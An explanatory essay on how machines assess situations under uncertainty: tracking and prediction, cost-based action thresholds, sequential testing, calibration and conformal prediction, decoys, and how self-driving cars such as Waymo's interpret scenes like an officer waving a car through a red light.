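The simplest projection repeats the Kalman filter's predict step without new measurements. The aircraft will be 7,500 metres nearer in 30 seconds if it keeps its course and speed, but the projection no longer holds if it turns. An uncertainty of 10 metres per second in its speed adds 300 metres of uncertainty to its predicted position.

Because people turn, newer predictors also use information about the surroundings. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) explains that driving systems supplement the tracks with lidar data and an overhead view of the scene. Predictors often produce several possible paths, each with a probability, rather than one average path. If a car approaching a junction may turn right or go straight on, the average path would take it over the kerb.

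Military projections must also allow for the opponent's reactions. In Steinberg's model, impact assessment includes estimating how one's own planned actions will affect the opponent's behaviour. If the ship points its fire-control radar at the aircraft to get a better measurement, a crew that was only watching may conclude the ship is about to fire. A projection that ignores this reaction could correctly predict an attack but miss that the ship's radar provoked it.

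### Where the speed comes from

A computer's speed alone would not be enough for some of these calculations, so designers also divide the work, do part of it in advance and leave some of it out.

Dividing the work lets many components run at once. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that detects objects about 30 times a second, plans its path 10 times a second and adjusts its flight 200 times a second, but updates its three-dimensional map only twice a second. Each component uses the latest output of the others, so none has to wait for the slowest, but the information they combine differs in age. A map that updates twice a second can be half a second out of date, and in that time a car at 25 metres per second travels 12.5 metres. The delay may matter if a worker steps into the road, though not for a fixed object such as a building.

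Stored models hold the results of work done in advance. A neural network can take weeks to train but runs in a fraction of a second. Bodenmüller's software looks up how informative a ship's identification signal is in a stored table instead of calculating it each time. The table's figures are reliable only under the conditions for which they were estimated. Bodenmüller warns that ships can easily fake the signal, so a table that suits peacetime shipping may be misleading in a war. Steinberg recommends estimating each source's reliability from all the information available, which is safer but loses some of the time saved.

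Pruning, the third method, leaves out unlikely possibilities. *Maneuvering, Multi-Target Tracking using Particle Filters* (2019) gives a formula for the number of ways to pair *K* tracks with *M* detections, allowing for missed objects and false detections:

*N* = Σ [*K*!/(*m*!(*K* − *m*)!)] × [*M*!/(*M* − *m*)!]

The sum runs over *m*, the number of tracks that have a detection, from zero to the smaller of *K* and *M*. For a single sweep, three tracks and three detections give 34 possibilities, five of each give 1,546, and ten of each give about 235 million. Gates greatly reduce these numbers. If each of the ten gates contains one detection that no other gate shares, only 1,024 possibilities remain, and the software can treat each track separately.

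Multiple-hypothesis trackers must also prune over time, because the possibilities multiply with every sweep. *Framework for Network-Constrained Tracking of Cyclists and Pedestrians* (2022) describes *N*-scan pruning, in which the software goes back *N* sweeps, keeps the branch it has selected and deletes those that diverge from it at that point. A larger *N* leaves more time for late evidence to change the answer, but needs more memory and computation.

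Pruning may discard correct information. A gate that admits 99 percent of true detections has a 45 percent chance of rejecting at least one in 60 sweeps. One missed detection seldom matters, since trackers can handle a few gaps. It matters more if the aircraft has begun to turn, because the detections outside the gate are then the first evidence of the turn. The same problem arises when software assesses whole situations, since the first reports of a surprise attack may look like bad data. Llinas and colleagues describe methods that can reject incoming information when it would move the estimate too far from the system's prediction, and they acknowledge the problem of telling whether a contradictory report reflects a real change in the world.

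A system can also save time by releasing its results before checking them. Llinas and colleagues accept that checks on quality and consistency cause delay, and report that the intelligence community was considering posting information before processing it. Users would receive it sooner but have to do more of the checking themselves.

### How early errors reach later steps

Each step uses the output of earlier ones. If the paths of a fighter and an airliner cross and the tracker confuses them, the airliner's identification signal is added to the fighter's record. The classifier may then apply Bayes' theorem correctly but use the wrong aircraft's signal. If each of the six steps were right 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all six would be right only 74 percent of the time.

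*HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much predicting the paths of road users can depend on linking detections over time. It removed the identities that link detections, so that the prediction program QCNet could no longer tell which past positions belonged to which vehicle. QCNet predicts six possible paths, and a miss means that even the best one ends more than 2 metres from the true position. Removing the identities raised the miss rate from 16 to 52 percent.

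This was more severe than ordinary tracking errors because every identity disappeared at once, and QCNet had not been trained for that. When Xu and colleagues retrained part of QCNet with past tracks randomly hidden, its miss rate fell to 21 percent. Much of the increase in misses therefore came from the lack of such training. Their own program, HiMAP, which reconstructs each vehicle's past from unlabelled detections, had a miss rate of 17 percent. HiMAP is most useful just after tracking fails. Once tracking resumes, QCNet needs 1.3 to 1.4 seconds to become more accurate than HiMAP, and vehicles travel an average of 10.7 metres in that time.

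Early errors can also make later steps overconfident. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that predict where pedestrians in surveillance video will walk. One program, VISTA, was trained on clean tracks and marked regions that should have contained the pedestrian's true position 95 percent of the time. With real tracker output from a street in Oxford, the regions contained it only 25.6 percent of the time. Two other programs reached 83 and 75 percent, so VISTA was an extreme case, but all three were overconfident.

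Da Silva Martins and colleagues then trained VISTA with simulated tracking errors, using a second model with access to the clean tracks to guide it. Its regions contained the true position 86 percent of the time, and the average error of the best of its 20 forecasts fell from 1.57 to 0.56 metres. The regions also grew almost tenfold, from 0.84 to 8.03 square metres, so a robot that must keep clear of the whole region is safer but has less room to move.

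Standard tests can hide such problems. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks typically give the predictor curated inputs, so performance may be much worse when real perception errors accumulate. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) argues that systems built from separate modules do not yet have a demonstrated, practical way to counteract this accumulation in real time. Errors accumulate partly because one module often passes on only a few figures, such as position and speed, and drops details that a later module could have used to detect a mistake.

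Training all the steps together as one network can preserve more of that detail, but *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that separate modules are easier to debug because most datasets provide the correct answer for each one.

Later steps can also send information back to earlier ones, as when concluding that a lane is closed helps the system identify an orange blur as a worker's vest. Llinas and colleagues would have the system check that such information is consistent and worth the extra time, and they add a stopping rule because the exchange could otherwise go on indefinitely. This feedback can correct an early error or reinforce it. Suppose the ship's computer wrongly concludes that an attack has begun and raises the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. It will then rate the next harmless aircraft that descends towards the ship over open sea as 85 percent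 likely to be hostile, which will seem to confirm the attack.

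## When should a machine act on its assessment, and when should it keep looking?

When a computer rates an approaching aircraft as 85 percent likely to be hostile, whether the ship should fire also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. The ship could fire at a harmless aircraft (a false alarm) or hold fire against a hostile one (a miss).

### The cost threshold

If *p* is the probability of danger, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm), while not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(miss). Acting is therefore the better choice when

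*p* > *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss))

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a fuller version that also counts losses from correct decisions, such as the interceptor the ship uses up when it fires at the right target. Elkan points out that it can be right to act on the less probable explanation, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

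The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Some invented ratios show how far it can move.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Act when danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard for a possible pedestrian, road behind empty | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Brake hard for a possible pedestrian, truck close behind | 1 : 20 | 4.8% |
| Fire at an object that cannot be carrying people | 1 : 50 | 2% |
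| Fire at an aircraft that may be an airliner | 3 : 1 | 75% |

The car should brake even for a pedestrian who is almost certainly not there if the road behind it is empty. If a truck is close behind, the car should wait for more evidence, because the truck could hit it if it brakes unnecessarily. The last row assumes that a wrongly fired missile would kill 150 passengers and that failing to fire at a hostile target would kill 50 sailors. Under those assumptions, the rule favours firing when the probability that the target is hostile is 85 percent.

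The formula assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If the interceptor hits only half the time, firing at a hostile aircraft saves 25 sailors on average instead of 50. That raises the threshold to 86 percent, so the ship should hold fire.

Nobody can measure these ratios precisely, and many people would object to weighing passengers against sailors at all. But any fixed threshold implies a ratio. A navy that requires 95 percent certainty before firing in effect treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss.

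Designers of driving software make the same choice, sometimes without noticing. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) propose that the user of a camera detector make it explicitly by choosing λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. The software then keeps a detection if its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). Many designers tune a detector for the best F1 score, a standard measure that balances the two kinds of error. Taylor and colleagues calculate that for their detector this is equivalent to setting λ to about 1.8, so a missed object, which may be a pedestrian, counts for less than two false alarms.

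Errors also differ in how serious they are. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a phantom object by how much speed it makes the car lose, and a missed object by the hardest braking it would later require. In two driving datasets, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the levels they had chosen as critical. A single threshold for every object does not account for these differences, such as whether a phantom object is on the pavement or in the lane.

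### Looking again

The cost threshold applies to a machine that must decide now. If it can wait, another look may change the probability. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) sets out the standard method for this case. After each observation, the machine multiplies the odds by that observation's likelihood ratio and compares the result with two limits. It acts if the odds are above the upper limit, dismisses the danger if they are below the lower one, and otherwise looks again.

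Suppose that 1 in 100 radar contacts is hostile, so the odds that a contact is hostile start at 1 to 99. The navy requires a 95 percent probability before the ship acts, which means odds of 19 to 1. Each look takes 4 seconds and may reveal a warning sign, such as a turn towards the ship, that is three times as common among hostile contacts as among harmless ones. If every look reveals the sign, each one triples the odds, so after *n* looks they are 3ⁿ to 99. To reach 19 to 1, 3ⁿ must be at least 1,881. Since 3⁶ is 729 and 3⁷ is 2,187, the ship needs seven looks, which take 28 seconds.

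| Looks, all showing the sign | Time | Probability that the contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 1% |
| 1 | 4 s | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8 s | 8.3% |
| 3 | 12 s | 21% |
| 4 | 16 s | 45% |
| 5 | 20 s | 71% |
| 6 | 24 s | 88% |
| 7 | 28 s | 96% |

The ship has only about 16 seconds to assess a Mach 3 missile, which would hit a second before the ship completed its seventh look.

Seven looks is an optimistic estimate. Suppose the sign appears in 75 percent of looks at a hostile contact and 25 percent of looks at a harmless one. A look without the sign then divides the odds by three, and only 13 percent of hostile contacts show the sign in seven looks in a row. If the ship dismisses any contact whose probability of being hostile falls below 0.1 percent, the test takes an average of 13 looks (53 seconds) for a hostile contact and 6 looks for a harmless one. The test wrongly dismisses 3.7 percent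 of the hostile contacts.

A different test would not save much time, because Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. To save time, the ship needs quicker or more informative looks. With a sensor whose likelihood ratio is 10, four looks in a row showing the sign would be enough, and they would take 16 seconds.

### When time runs out

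With the weaker sensor, the ship's confidence in its assessment is at most 45 percent by the deadline. It can then accept a lower standard of evidence, take a reversible action, or use a default.

A lower standard of evidence has some mathematical support. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu proved that the evidence required should fall as a deadline approaches, until the thresholds for accepting each explanation meet and the machine must choose. Without a deadline, the thresholds stay fixed. The proof also covers uncertain deadlines, as when a ship has only a rough estimate of a missile's speed.

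When there is no time for another look, the decision depends only on whether the probability exceeds the threshold set by the relative harm of a false alarm and a miss. Whether to fire at 45 percent therefore depends on why the navy required 95 percent. If the navy considers a false alarm 19 times as bad as a miss, the deadline does not justify firing. If the contact cannot be carrying people and the threshold is 2 percent, the ship should fire. In that case, it had enough evidence after one look and waited only because looking again did no harm before the deadline.

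Frazier and Yu assume that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing. If guessing is worse, the best policy may be to let the deadline pass, and the range of probabilities at which the machine should keep looking can widen with time. A planned strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow is one such case.

In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) fix the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and then look for the test that gains the most value from timely detections. That value may vanish at a deadline or decline gradually. The ship's case lies in between, because the ship runs out of time for a second shot before it runs out of time for a first. Clerico and colleagues note that a test that is best in the long run can be worse than others when the deadline is fixed. They also prove that the best test needs to track only the time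 and the evidence accumulated so far, which limits what a computer has to store.

A false alarm does little harm when the action is reversible, so the threshold for acting can be low. Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph detects what may be an obstacle 60 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed for one second, it then has 0.55 seconds left before it must brake hard to stop in time. If it brakes gently during that second, at 2 m/s², it has 0.97 seconds left. Gentle braking barely disturbs the passengers and nearly doubles the time left to keep looking.

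A ship can similarly turn, call the aircraft by radio or ready an interceptor without firing. The ship can reverse these steps, but the aircraft's crew may react to some of them before it does.

Designers have to choose beforehand what the machine does by default when time runs out and the evidence supports neither explanation. A car usually slows down, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, so the right default depends on context that the software may have failed to work out. If a ship fires by default, any sensor fault could lead to an attack, but a ship that holds fire could be lost if a sensor fails while it is really under attack.

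### Anytime algorithms

The machine may also need more time to compute, even when it has all the data it will get. An anytime algorithm produces a usable answer early and improves it as it runs, so a user can interrupt the algorithm and take the best answer so far.

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program built by the Swedish Defence Research Agency that looks for the best places to put up to 16 platoons facing an enemy advance. With 14 possible locations, there are up to 14¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁸, arrangements. The program simulates 256 widely spread arrangements, alters and combines the better ones to produce new candidates, and discards the worst. For ten platoons, it finishes after about 4,500 arrangements, in an average of 456 seconds on twelve processor cores.

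A platoon moving at the simulation's 30 kilometres an hour covers 3.8 kilometres in 456 seconds, so a commander may well want to interrupt the program. The risk of interrupting it depends on the problem. With ten platoons, many arrangements stop the enemy, and the program finds one quickly. With seven, the fewest that can succeed, winning arrangements are rare, so an early answer is more likely to fail. The program should therefore report how good its current answer is and whether it is still improving.

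That score is only as accurate as the simulation, in which the enemy follows fixed routes however the fighting goes. The calculation also leaves out terrain and weather. More computing time improves the plan against this simplified enemy, but may not improve it against a real one.

### Why repeated looks prove less than they seem to

The calculation with seven looks treats each one as independent evidence. In practice, the looks share the same aircraft, sensor and weather, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next.

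Suppose that 1 in 100 harmless contacts has some lasting feature, such as an unusual flight path, that produces the warning sign at every look. The other harmless contacts show the sign in 24 percent of looks, so the sign still has a likelihood ratio of 3 in a single look. After seven signs in a row, the ship's computer still calculates a 96 percent probability that the contact is hostile. But among 10,000 contacts, about 13 of the 100 hostile ones show the sign seven times in a row, and so do about 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The true probability is therefore 12 percent. An eighth look would add almost no information, whereas a radio reply or a flight schedule could settle whether the contact is hostile.

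Software can double-count position estimates as well as reports. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two estimates each have a variance of 1 and contain the same error. A computer that combines them as if they were independent calculates a variance of 0.5, even though the second estimate adds no information.

A method called covariance intersection avoids this by not counting the improvement unless the relationship between the errors is known. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on robot control, notes that the method also discards some real information and that designers still have to decide where in a system to use it.

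Engineers can look for overconfidence by comparing a filter's predictions with the measurements that follow, as Gammelli and colleagues recommend. In the earlier tracking example, the difference between the predicted and measured range had a standard deviation of 50 metres. If the differences are typically twice as large, the filter's model omits something, perhaps that two of its sources share a map or an earlier estimate. This check cannot reveal a constant error, because a radar that always reads 200 metres too far will match predictions made from its own past readings.

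Missed detections also come in runs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses the vehicle in 10 percent of frames at random, the chance of missing it in nine given consecutive frames is one in a billion. If low sun or some other lasting cause makes each miss 90 percent likely to be followed by another, the chance is about 4 percent at the same average miss rate.

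*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports similar results from simulations. When a car followed another vehicle, raising the detection rate above about 75 percent did not reduce collisions, and even a car with a low detection rate could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short. A test that reports only the average detection rate therefore misses much of the risk.

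### Can the machine tell that its probabilities are wrong?

All these rules need calibrated probabilities. A system is calibrated if 80 percent of the things it rates as 80 percent likely turn out to be true, and likewise for other ratings. To measure calibration, engineers group predictions by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the proportion that was right, and average the differences. If a detector is correct on 70 of the 100 objects it rated at 90 percent and 60 of the 100 it rated at 60 percent, its calibration error is 10 percentage points.

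Engineers can often correct a miscalibrated detector without retraining it. They run it on labelled examples and fit a curve that converts its raw scores into the frequencies they observe. The correction is reliable only while conditions resemble those of the examples. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two driving detectors on ordinary data and on data with ten kinds of simulated corruption.

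| Average calibration error | Camera detector | Lidar detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, uncorrected | 8.6 points | 15.5 points |
| Ordinary data, best standard correction | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Corrupted data, uncorrected | 13.0 | 22.5 |
| Corrupted data, same correction | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Corrupted data, correction that allows for unfamiliar inputs | 7.2 | 6.9 |

The correction still helped on corrupted data, but the remaining error was more than twice as large for the camera and almost four times as large for the lidar. An error of 7 points would change some decisions near the ship's 75 percent threshold, but it would make the probabilities useless to a car that should brake at 0.1 percent.

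Real fog can cause a similar problem. Taylor and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that each detection was real. Its average error on ordinary road images was only 0.11 points, but in fog, 17 percent of the detections it rated near 9.1 percent were real. A user who set λ to 10 expected to accept ten false alarms for each avoided miss, but in fog was in effect accepting only about five.

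If only the base rate has changed since training, the machine can recalculate its probabilities exactly, using a formula from Elkan. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless aircraft gives an aircraft a 95 percent probability of being hostile, or odds of 19 to 1. Where only 1 aircraft in 100 is hostile, the odds become 19 to 99, a probability of 16 percent. The formula works only if hostile and harmless aircraft each look the same to the sensors as they did in training. Fog breaks this condition because it changes how objects look.

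Newer training methods may make calibration less fragile. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a method with lower calibration error than most alternatives at every tested level of image corruption. This result is relative, so even the best method may be too poorly calibrated for a particular threshold.

Checking calibration also requires knowing what was true. In driving, people can label the objects afterwards in millions of examples. A navy has very few real attacks to compare with its computer's predictions, and it may never learn whether a pilot who turned away had intended to attack. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies uncertain labels as a distinct source of calibration error.

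### Unfamiliar inputs

A machine might instead try to recognise when conditions differ from those in its training data. Beemelmanns and colleagues measure how closely the detector's internal description of an object resembles its descriptions of correctly detected training objects. When the resemblance is weak, the software adjusts its confidence. The resemblance fell as they artificially brightened the test images, so the measure responds to changed conditions.

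The adjustment reduced the calibration error by only about 0.2 points on the corrupted data, but it cut the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points for the camera detector trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. The software cannot determine how wrong its estimate is just from detecting that an input is unfamiliar.

An object that the detector misses completely has no internal description to compare and no confidence score to correct. In the tests by Taylor and colleagues, the detector missed 11 to 18 percent of the objects however low they set the threshold.

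### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not require the machine's probabilities to be right. Engineers take labelled examples that they did not use for training and choose a threshold that would have kept the errors on those examples within a chosen limit. A version called conformal risk control limits the average proportion of objects missed. If *R* is that proportion over *n* calibration images, the threshold must satisfy

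[*n*/(*n* + 1)] × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the limit. With 99 images and a limit of 20 percent, the detector may miss at most 19.2 percent of the objects in the calibration images. The small margin allows for chance. The expected proportion missed in a new image is then at most 20 percent, however the detector works.

This guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. When a car drives into fog, its camera records one foggy image after another, so the assumption fails. The guarantee also holds only on average over images, so it does not show that the detector has found the pedestrian in the current one.

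Taylor and colleagues tested detection thresholds meant to miss no more than 20 percent of objects. A single threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand missed 25 percent of the objects in fog, and a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Setting a separate threshold for each condition kept misses within the limit, but at night it produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car cannot brake for all of those, so it would need another way to decide which detections to act on, and that method would also make errors.

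Separate thresholds also require the car to identify correctly which condition it is in before it can rely on the guarantee for the rest of its assessment. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from the camera alone and could not reliably detect fog.

### The age of the data

Old information can be misleading even if it was accurate when recorded. A Kalman filter allows for this in its tracks, but software does not always do the same for stored facts. If a type of building has a 10 percent chance of changing its use each year, a building recorded correctly five years ago has only a 59 percent chance of having kept the same use throughout, though its database entry looks the same. The system should keep the date of the original observation with each record, since copying a file gives it a new date even if no one has looked at the building again. Checking the observation date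 against a maximum age takes almost no computing time and can prompt a new look.

### Deception

An opponent, unlike fog, can respond to the detector's threshold. Decoys imitate a real target, camouflage hides one, and false signals make a sensor detect something that is not there. All three work by reducing the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If a decoy shows a warning sign as often as a real missile does, the sign's likelihood ratio between the two is 1, and looking for it seven times is no better than looking once for telling them apart.

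An opponent can also weaken the machine's checks on itself. A good decoy looks familiar, so software that searches for unfamiliar inputs may accept it. An opponent who changes tactics after engineers have calibrated the system breaks the assumption behind conformal prediction. Sensors that measure different physical properties offer more protection than repeated looks with one sensor, because the decoy has to imitate the target in several ways.

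Remembering an object after the system stops detecting it can also help. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway. When the lead vehicle disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision. The vehicle reappeared before the impact, but the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began an average of 0.6 seconds late. Keeping the old track a little longer would have given the controller a better chance of stopping the car in time.

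An opponent can also exploit the threshold. If nine of every ten incoming objects are decoys, each has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a ship with a threshold of 2 percent fires at all of them. The threshold should rise as the ship's interceptors run low, because wasting one then does more harm. But a high threshold helps an opponent who can make a real missile look harmless. Cautious defaults can be exploited too, because someone who knows that a machine holds fire or stops whenever its sensor readings conflict can try to make them conflict.

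## How does a self-driving car work out what kind of scene it is in?

A driverless car that is first in line at a red light should go if a police officer waves it through, even though stopping is usually a safe default. Its cameras detect the red light and a person standing in the road, either of which would normally be a reason to wait. To decide to go, the software has to work out that the person is an officer, that the officer is waving at this car and not at the next lane, and that an officer's instruction overrides the light.

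### Where the context comes from

A self-driving car has some of the context before the trip begins. Engineers choose the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend the system to work. This is called the operational design domain, and it rules out many scenes. Software for a city without snow, for example, doesn't need to check whether snow has covered the lane markings. Many cars also carry a detailed map of lanes, stop lines and traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior" and as one more input alongside the sensors, which lets the onboard computer focus on what is new, such as a detour. At the junction, the map links the red light to the car's lane, which is correct on almost any other day but misleading while the officer is there.

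A self-driving car uses sensors to detect what is around it. Waymo combines lidar for shapes and distances, cameras for signs and the colour of lights, and radar, which also works in heavy rain and fog, for speed. The behaviour of other road users helps the car interpret what it detects. If the cross traffic has a green light but is not moving, someone is probably holding it back, so a person in the road is more likely to be directing traffic. The car also predicts other road users' paths to judge whether the junction will stay clear while it crosses. Traffic rules then determine what the car may do, and *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, puts a police officer's instruction first in their order of priority.

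A car that is still unsure can ask a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff answer specific questions from the software, which can use or reject their advice. They do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty for 3,000 cars. The median network delay is 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad, so a question and its answer spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit. The person also needs time to understand the scene, so asking is acceptable for a car waiting at a junction but much too slow for one about to hit somebody.

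Outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on help from remote staff. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often these staff intervene, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

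Remote staff can also fall behind when many cars need help for the same reason. In December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The software treats a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from staff. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion.

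In an invented example, 800 cars each ask remote staff one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seven people can handle that work, but if a blackout makes each car ask every four minutes, it takes 100. Waymo's remedy was to send information about outages to the whole fleet, so that each car has this context before it reaches a traffic light that is out. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed to images of stranded robotaxis blocking one another, a problem that is hard to solve if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

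### Separate modules

In the traditional, modular design, a perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction module adds their likely paths, and a planning module chooses a path for the car that obeys the traffic rules. Each module passes a fixed set of facts to the next.

At the junction, the perception software has to label the person as an officer and recognise the gesture. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026), a study of Chinese police signals, explains why this is harder than classifying a short clip. The software processes continuous video, can use only past frames, and should not switch between answers while the officer's arms pass through intermediate positions. Averaging over half a second of video would reduce the switching but delay recognition of a signal to stop. Training data are also scarce. The only public dataset the 2025 survey found contains 21 videos, some shot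 indoors, of people imitating eight gestures.

If the perception system recognises the officer's gesture, planning is fairly easy. Engineers can write a rule that puts an officer's command above a traffic light, test it, and rely on it in places where the car has never driven. If the car still fails to move, they should be able to tell from its records whether the detector missed the officer, the gesture classifier chose the wrong command or the planner lacked the rule.

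The weakness of this design is that engineers must decide beforehand which facts the modules exchange. If an officer waves the car through a red light but perception passes on only "pedestrian, stationary, 12 metres ahead", the planner has no information about the wave, and the car waits. Perception must report whom the officer is addressing as well as the gesture. Engineers must also anticipate the other people who direct traffic, such as road workers and bystanders at a crash.

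Even with a good gesture classifier, the car may have to wait. If entering the junction wrongly is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the threshold from the previous section is 100/101, so the car should go only if it is more than 99 percent sure. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time does not meet that threshold by itself, so the car needs more evidence, such as the stationary cross traffic or an answer from remote staff. Waiting can also do harm, particularly if the officer is clearing a way for an ambulance. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a November 2026 recall partly concerned junctions where people direct traffic.

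### A fast path and a slow path

Large learned models reduce the need to specify every fact in advance. Waymo began with specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic-light changes, but found them impossible to maintain at scale. It has since merged many of them into fewer, larger models that learn from data which details matter. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further, with end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that it had tried purely end-to-end systems and they did not meet its safety standard at the scale of its service. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the two companies' designs closer than the dispute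 suggests.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two paths. On the fast path, a sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs detected objects, their properties, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can preserve details no label covers. On the slow path, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. If a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, for example, the fast path may find enough room to pass, while the slow path signals that the car should turn around. The world decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate a trajectory for the car.

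Waymo uses two paths because it has found vision-language models too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space. It does not give a delay for either path in its two posts. The full models are also too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, a process called distillation.

The slow path has time to interpret the officer's wave because the car is already stationary and can wait a second or two. Waymo gives an officer's hand signals at a collision as an example of what the vision-language model is for. But the slow path's output becomes less useful once the car moves. If the officer suddenly raises a palm when the car is travelling at 5 metres per second and accelerating at 2 m/s², the car travels another 6 metres in the second that a slow model might need to respond. The fast path therefore has to detect the danger without waiting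 for the slow path.

The slow path may also misread the gesture. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen (2025) tested general models that had no special training for the task. Their F1 scores were between 0.14 and 0.39, where 1 is perfect, while captions written by an expert scored 0.70. A model that has learned what police officers do can still fail to follow a moving arm, though newer models, or models trained on driving data, may do considerably better.

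Training a model to drive can even weaken its wider knowledge. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a street scene affect the car and what would happen if those things changed. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general models built on the same language model. The best of the 13 answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, while random guessing would score about 46 percent. The officer scene would be a difficult case for this kind of test because the red light is conspicuous but temporarily irrelevant to what the car should do.

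| What the car must get right | Separate modules | Large learned model |
|---|---|---|
| The person is an officer | Needs a category for officers and examples of the local uniform | Wider knowledge may cover unfamiliar uniforms, but the model may also accept anyone in a bright vest |
| The officer is waving at this car | Needs a gesture label and an estimate of whom the officer is facing | Can use the whole scene, but may misread the arm |
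| The officer overrides the light | A written rule that engineers can test | Learned from examples, most of which show cars stopping at red lights |
| The officer changes the signal to "stop" | Quick if the classifier recognises it | Depends on the fast path |

Waymo tries to keep some of the advantages of separate modules. Its model still outputs explicit objects and road features, which other software can check, and a separate validation layer tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. At the junction, however, this layer could block the right action, because driving through a red light is normally illegal. It must therefore also take the officer into account, and if it uses the same gesture reading as the driving model, it will repeat any mistake in that reading. The layer is better suited to checks that need little context, such as whether the car would hit somebody.

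### Models that write out their reasoning

Vision-language-action models turn camera images into a driving path and write out their reasoning along the way. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It first writes a short explanation that links what it has detected to a decision, such as moving right to avoid construction barriers. A second component, the action expert, then computes 64 points along the car's path, one every tenth of a second. It starts with random accelerations and steering curves and refines them in a few steps, using the model's internal record of the images and the explanation.

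NVIDIA measured how long each stage took on one of its high-end graphics processors.

| Stage | Path only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the camera images | 3.4 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Process the images and route in the language model | 16.5 ms | 16.5 ms |
| Write the reasoning (40 tokens, or word fragments) | none | 70 ms |
| Compute the path | 8.8 ms | 8.8 ms |
| Total | 29 ms | 99 ms |

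At 45 mph, the car travels 1.4 metres during the 70 milliseconds of reasoning. That is much less than the 30 metres it would cover during a person's 1.5-second reaction, but the distance grows with the length of the explanation. At the same token rate, 200 tokens would take 350 milliseconds. NVIDIA saved time elsewhere by not writing out the path token by token, which would have taken 222 milliseconds instead of 8.8.

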